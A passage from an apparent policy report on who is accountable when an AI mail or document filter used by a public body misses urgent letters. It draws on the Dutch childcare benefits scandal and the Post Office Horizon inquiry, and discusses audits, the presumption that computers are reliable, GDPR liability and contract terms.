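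A department can commission an audit of its own filter at any time, but outsiders have less power to force one. The head of the National Audit Office chooses its value-for-money studies, and members of Parliament can propose a subject but cannot order a study. The Dutch court of audit also sets its own programme. The European Court of Auditors audits EU funds, so it would rarely have reason to examine a national benefits office's post.

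Regulators can compel some audits. Data protection authorities in the EU can carry out audits and demand information, and the British regulator can require a department to submit to an assessment. These audits would examine how the department handles personal data, which could include recall if the regulator treats a missed letter as a failure of fairness or accuracy. Under Article 77 of the AI Act, a national body that protects fundamental rights can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical testing if the documents don't show whether someone has broken the law. This power applies only to high-risk systems, so it would not cover a filter for ministers' mail.

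## Who is responsible: the Dutch benefits and Post Office inquiries

If an audit shows that a filter misses 100 urgent letters a month, somebody has to explain why and somebody has to correct it. Until they do, the people who wrote the letters bear the consequences. Responsibility is easiest to assign when we ask separately who must explain the failure, who can correct it, and who suffers from it, because these are often different people.

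Besides the sender, a filter usually involves four parties. The minister answers to Parliament for the department. The department chooses to use the filter and decides what staff do with its output. The supplier builds the filter and often maintains it. The model maker trains the language model inside it and may not know that the department uses the model. Official inquiries have examined two cases, one Dutch and one British, that did not involve language models. In both, the people who could explain or correct a fault did neither, and others suffered as a result.

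### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office paid childcare benefit in advance and checked later whether parents were entitled to it. Parents who couldn't prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs often had to repay a whole year's benefit, even if only a small part was in doubt. The Council of State upheld this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. Tens of thousands of parents got into serious difficulty, and many had debts they could not repay.

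From 2013 the office used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. According to Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), these officials were not told why the model had given an application a high score. The official handling a parent's case therefore could not tell her why the office was checking her. As with SyRI, human review did not make the selection any easier to challenge.

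In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority reported that the benefits office's model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as an indicator, which the authority found unlawful and discriminatory. The office had also kept the second nationality of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens when it no longer needed to, and had used nationality to look for organised fraud. In December 2021 the authority fined the tax office €2.75 million. The fine was paid from public funds, not by the officials who had approved the indicator.

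The model accounts for only part of the scandal, because fraud teams also selected families without using it. In a case known as CAF 11, the office stopped the benefit of about 300 families who used the same childminding agency. When parents appealed, it withheld relevant documents from the courts.

#### The memo of March 2017

Sandra Palmen, a senior lawyer at the benefits office, examined the CAF 11 case in March 2017. She wrote in an internal memo that the office had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. Managers received the memo but did not follow its advice. Parliament did not receive it until October 2020.

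The National Ombudsman published similar criticism in August 2017, five months after the memo, and also recommended compensation. The memo's disappearance therefore does not by itself explain why parents waited so long. But the Ombudsman was an outsider, and the office could treat his report as one opinion among several. The office would have found it much harder to keep defending the case if parents and judges had known that its own lawyer considered it indefensible.

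In December 2020, a parliamentary committee's report, *Ongekend onrecht* (Unprecedented Injustice), blamed Parliament for passing a harsh law, the tax office for applying it without regard to individual circumstances, and the administrative courts for upholding it. It also found that ministers and Parliament had received poor information. The government resigned in January 2021, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, also led the next one. The report of a second inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* (Blind to People and the Law), covered fraud policy over a longer period. Published in February 2024, it too found failures in all three branches of the state, and it warned that people could become victims in the same way again.

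Both committees were probably right to spread the blame so widely, but that does not settle who had to act on Palmen's memo in March 2017. No rule obliged the managers to answer it or show it to anyone outside the office, so they could read it and do nothing.

### The Post Office and Horizon

In 1999, the Post Office, a company owned by the British government, began to install Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, who run branches under contract, had to cover the shortfalls that Horizon showed in their accounts, and the Post Office prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. The Post Office was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor in these cases.

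The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that around 1,000 people were wrongly convicted between 1999 and 2015. Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry, found a "real possibility" that the scandal led 13 people to kill themselves. He also found that Post Office bosses should have known the Horizon system was faulty while they maintained it was accurate.

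Fujitsu's support staff kept a log of known errors in Horizon, which defendants generally did not see. In 2010, staff from Fujitsu and the Post Office discussed a bug that had affected the accounts of about 60 branches, and recorded that it could affect court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's figures. In 2013, a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence for the prosecution had not told the courts about bugs he knew of. People appealing against their convictions learned of this advice only in 2020. The High Court had ruled in December 2019 that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls and had done so.

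Fujitsu sold the Post Office software with bugs in it, and its staff could change branch accounts remotely. It also supplied the data and witnesses for prosecutions. The head of its European business told the inquiry in January 2024 that Fujitsu and the Post Office had both known of bugs from an early stage, and he called it shameful that his company's witness statements had left them out.

The ministers who oversaw the Post Office generally treated Horizon as an operational matter for the company. Subpostmasters repaid the shortfalls from their own savings, though they could neither explain them nor correct the software. Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) also prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters for benefit fraud, with support from the Post Office.

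#### What the inquiry has published

Williams published the first of six volumes on 8 July 2025. It covers the harm to those affected and the compensation schemes. The other five will cover events in order, from Horizon's beginnings to the aftermath of the subpostmasters' civil case. A year later, Williams (2026) said in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that this work was "still some months away" from being ready.

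The delay is partly due to a legal requirement that he warn the people he intends to criticise and let them respond. By July 2026 he had sent these warnings for Volumes 2 and 3 only. He will publish all five volumes together because he thinks readers cannot properly understand them separately. The police are also waiting for the final report before they recommend charges, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*. The volumes still to come will contain the inquiry's detailed findings on who knew of the faults and who kept them from the courts.

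### The presumption that computers work properly

Section 69 of a 1984 Act used to require anyone relying on a computer document in court to show, among other things, that the computer had been working properly. The Barrister's *Evidence from computers* recounts that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, concluded in 1997 that the section served "no useful purpose". Computer Weekly revealed that the Post Office had written in 1995 to support a change. Parliament repealed the section, and since 2000 courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. If there is such evidence, the party relying on the computer has to prove that it worked.

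Mason's *The presumption that computers are reliable* explains that, in principle, rebutting the presumption takes little evidence. A subpostmaster could have done it with a few pages of the error log, but the log belonged to Fujitsu.

Elkington, in *Establishing innocence when computer data indicates guilt*, argues that proper disclosure would have prevented the wrongful convictions without any change to the presumption. PROBabLE Futures (2025), an academic project on AI in criminal justice, wants to move the burden of proof to the prosecution, because a defendant can hardly explain the workings of a system that even a software expert may not understand. Elkington's argument is stronger for Horizon, since the evidence existed and others withheld it. For a document filter, the case for moving the burden is stronger. If nobody has ever sampled what the filter discards, a prosecutor can disclose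 everything she has and the defence still won't know how often the filter misses letters.

#### Attempts at reform

In January 2025, the UK Government asked for evidence on the presumption. Its call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), suggested limiting any reform to evidence generated by software, including AI, and excluding material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. Without that limit, prosecutors might have to prove that a phone worked before they could use a text message.

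In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment in the House of Lords to abolish the presumption that computers are reliable, and then withdrew it. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing supporter of the subpostmasters, said the minister was determined to deal with the problem through the rules of criminal procedure instead (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). He cited a letter in which she told him that France, Germany and India all apply stricter tests to computer evidence. He also complained that changing the rules would leave the "absurdity" of the presumption in place.

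The rules may not be able to do much more than that. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee agreed in its *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026) that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption is also a common law rule. The committee's amendments that month, most of which took effect in October, did not change the parts on expert evidence and hearsay, so the presumption appears to be still in force in December 2026.

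#### The presumption and a filter's records

Suppose DWP prosecutes a woman for failing to report that her partner had moved in. She says she reported it by letter, but the department's log shows one letter from her, labelled "change of bank". Under the government's suggested boundary, the label would be software-generated evidence, and the scan of the letter would presumably count as a mere recording. The label hardly matters if the scan survives, because the court can read the letter itself. But if the department has deleted the scan, the label may be the only official evidence of what she wrote.

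The presumption is a poor guide here even if nobody disputes it. A classifier with a recall of 80% misses a fifth of the letters it should flag, even when it works as its developers intended. Proving that it worked properly on the day would not show that this label was right. The court would need to know how often letters like hers get the wrong label. This case directly raises the question Baroness Kidron asked in the March debate, which Parallel Parliament also reproduces: how can someone contest computer evidence without proper access to the system that produced it?

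### Whether a filter would have found the warnings

In both cases, people and institutions, rather than AI, withheld information. Managers did not answer Palmen's memo, and the Post Office did not tell defendants about bugs. The cases show that losing information can do serious harm, but they are not evidence that language models lose more of it than officials do. Models also lack one motive officials may have for withholding information, which is to protect a career or reputation.

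A filter would have made little difference to the memo in March 2017. A good one might have labelled it "legal advice" and sent it to the managers responsible for the CAF 11 case, who already had it. A system that summarised internal papers for the state secretary might have helped more, if its summary had included a senior lawyer's recommendation to pay compensation. But it might instead have shortened the memo to "legal concerns about one case", which would have given the state secretary no reason to ask for the original. Much would have depended on who wrote the system's instructions. If the benefits office had chosen the categories, it would probably not have included one for evidence that the office itself had acted unlawfully.

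A model could have helped far more in 2019 and 2020, when people outside the office were looking for documents about CAF 11. Even a mediocre search tool would probably have found a memo that named the case, but somebody would have had to include the memo in the collection and let an outsider run the search. Similarly, software could have compared Horizon's error log with the dates and branches in pending prosecutions, but only if Fujitsu had handed over the log and the prosecutor had wanted the results.

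Prosecutors now face this question in practice. Law360's *AI Disclosure Reforms May Shift UK Fraud Fight Tactics* reports on reforms that give them new AI tools, which could make it easier to meet their disclosure duties in economic crime cases. If a model marks an error report as irrelevant, the defence may never learn that it exists. A prosecutor who reads a sample of the rejected documents has some protection against the model's errors, but if the prosecutor would rather not find the report, only a sample read by someone independent offers any protection.

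### One missed letter

In the earlier example, the letter from the claimant who fled her husband waited nine days. A contractor had built the filter for her benefits office using another company's model. The delay could have had several causes, and a different party could correct each one.

| What went wrong | Who can correct it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| The recognition software turned "hit" into "hat" | Contractor | The scan and the text that the model received |
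| The label sentence for domestic abuse was too narrow | Contractor, with the department's approval | Examples of missed letters |
| The threshold was too high | Department | Scores, and staff time to read more letters |
| A new version of the model gave such letters lower scores | Model maker, or the department if it can keep the old version | Results from both versions on the same letters |
| The filter flagged the letter, but nobody opened the report | Department | The time at which a person first opened the letter |

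The claimant cannot tell these apart. Data protection law reduces this problem for her because it looks to the controller, the party that decides why and how to use personal data. Here that is the department. The contractor is normally a processor, which handles the letters on the department's instructions. If the contractor also used the letters to improve a product for other customers, it would become a controller for that use.

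As controller, the department must show that it handles the letters lawfully, and it cannot pass this duty on by contract. If a breach of the GDPR harmed the claimant, she can claim full compensation from the department, which can then recover the contractor's share. The contractor, as processor, is liable only if it broke its own duties under the regulation or departed from lawful instructions. The UK GDPR works the same way. A late answer is not a breach in itself, so she would have to show, for example, that the department had handled her data unfairly or inaccurately.

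The AI Act divides duties between provider and deployer, but a department that commissions a high-risk filter for its own use is generally both. The department is then responsible for any poor testing by the provider, though the Act will require a written agreement for component suppliers to give it the information and technical access it needs.

The model maker's duties are lighter still. The Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to document them for the businesses that build on them, but BART-large-mnli is probably too small and narrow to count as one. Its makers released it free under a licence that excludes any warranty, so a department that uses it has no one to complain to about the model. This may be fair, since the researchers never suggested using it to find people at risk of suicide, but it means that whoever chose the model for that purpose has to test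 it.

#### Terms to agree before the contract starts

The Post Office's contract with Fujitsu allowed it a limited number of requests a year for detailed audit data, with charges for any beyond that. The party with the greatest need to investigate a shortfall, the subpostmaster, had no right to the data at all. A department that buys a document filter can avoid a similar position if the contract provides for:

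- access for the department and its auditors, without a fee for each request, to the text, score and model version behind every label, including those of unflagged letters;
- permission to test the filter on the department's own letters and publish the recall;
- prompt notice of every fault the supplier knows of, including faults that another customer discovered;
- notice before the model changes, with enough time to run both versions on the same letters;
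- the same rights against subcontractors, and no confidentiality clause that binds the department in front of a court or regulator.

The GDPR already requires a processor to let the controller audit it, but these audits concern data protection and may not cover recall. A small council may struggle to get such terms from a large software company, which sells the same service to thousands of customers. Councils could negotiate together, or use a model they can run themselves. If a supplier refuses even to say when the model changes, the council can still buy the product for less sensitive post.

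#### A named senior owner

Contract rights achieve little if no one uses them, so a department needs one senior official who owns the filter, with the power to change its threshold, pay for samples of the letters it discards, and switch it off. An analyst can't do this job because she can't assign staff to read more letters, and a minister can't because she answers for hundreds of other systems.

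The owner should also receive warnings. If Palmen's managers had been obliged to answer her memo in writing and copy the answer to an auditor, they could still have rejected her advice, but only by leaving a reason that somebody else could read. The same rule could apply to warnings from an engineer at the supplier who finds a bug, or a clerk who finds an urgent letter in the slow queue.

Someone also has to remain responsible for each tool when departments are reorganised. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the official record of the Consult tool, but Mishcon de Reya notes that the government abolished the department after the change of prime minister in July 2026 and divided its work among other departments. Somebody should have been named to take over each of its tools, along with the test results and unresolved complaints.

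### Whether blame should follow control

One view is that whoever could have prevented a failure should take the blame for it. This is fair to officials, who cannot correct a bug that a supplier hides from them, and it gives each party a reason to fix the faults it can. It also avoids the problem Green criticised in oversight rules, that the reviewer at the end of the process takes the blame for the software. If the public body always pays, a supplier that conceals a fault may lose nothing. *We apologise unreservedly*, the Post Office's response to Volume 1, reports that Post Office schemes had paid over £1.2 billion to 9,100 people. In January 2024, Fujitsu had acknowledged only a moral obligation to contribute.

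The opposing view is that the public body is accountable no matter who was at fault. The claimant wrote to a benefits office. She did not choose its contractor, and she has no contract with the company that trained the model. If blame goes only to whoever controlled the part that failed, she first has to find out which of five things went wrong, using records she doesn't have. Each party can also blame another with some justification. The model maker can point to the contractor's label sentence, the contractor to the department's threshold, and the department to the model.

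The second view is better for deciding what the department owes the claimant, and the first is better for deciding what happens afterwards between the department, its contractor and the model maker. The GDPR's compensation rule already combines them this way. The department would apologise, read the letter and pay what it owes without waiting for the technical investigation, then recover money from the contractor if the contractor's error caused the delay.

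Under this arrangement, taxpayers carry the loss whenever the contract caps the supplier's liability or the supplier goes bankrupt. But the department, unlike the claimant, can negotiate the cap and check the supplier's finances before it signs.

Discipline for individuals is a separate matter and should depend on what they knew and could do. A clerk who followed the label on her screen has done little wrong if nobody gave her time to read the whole letter. The manager who set that pace, or who did not answer a warning about missed letters, has much more to explain.
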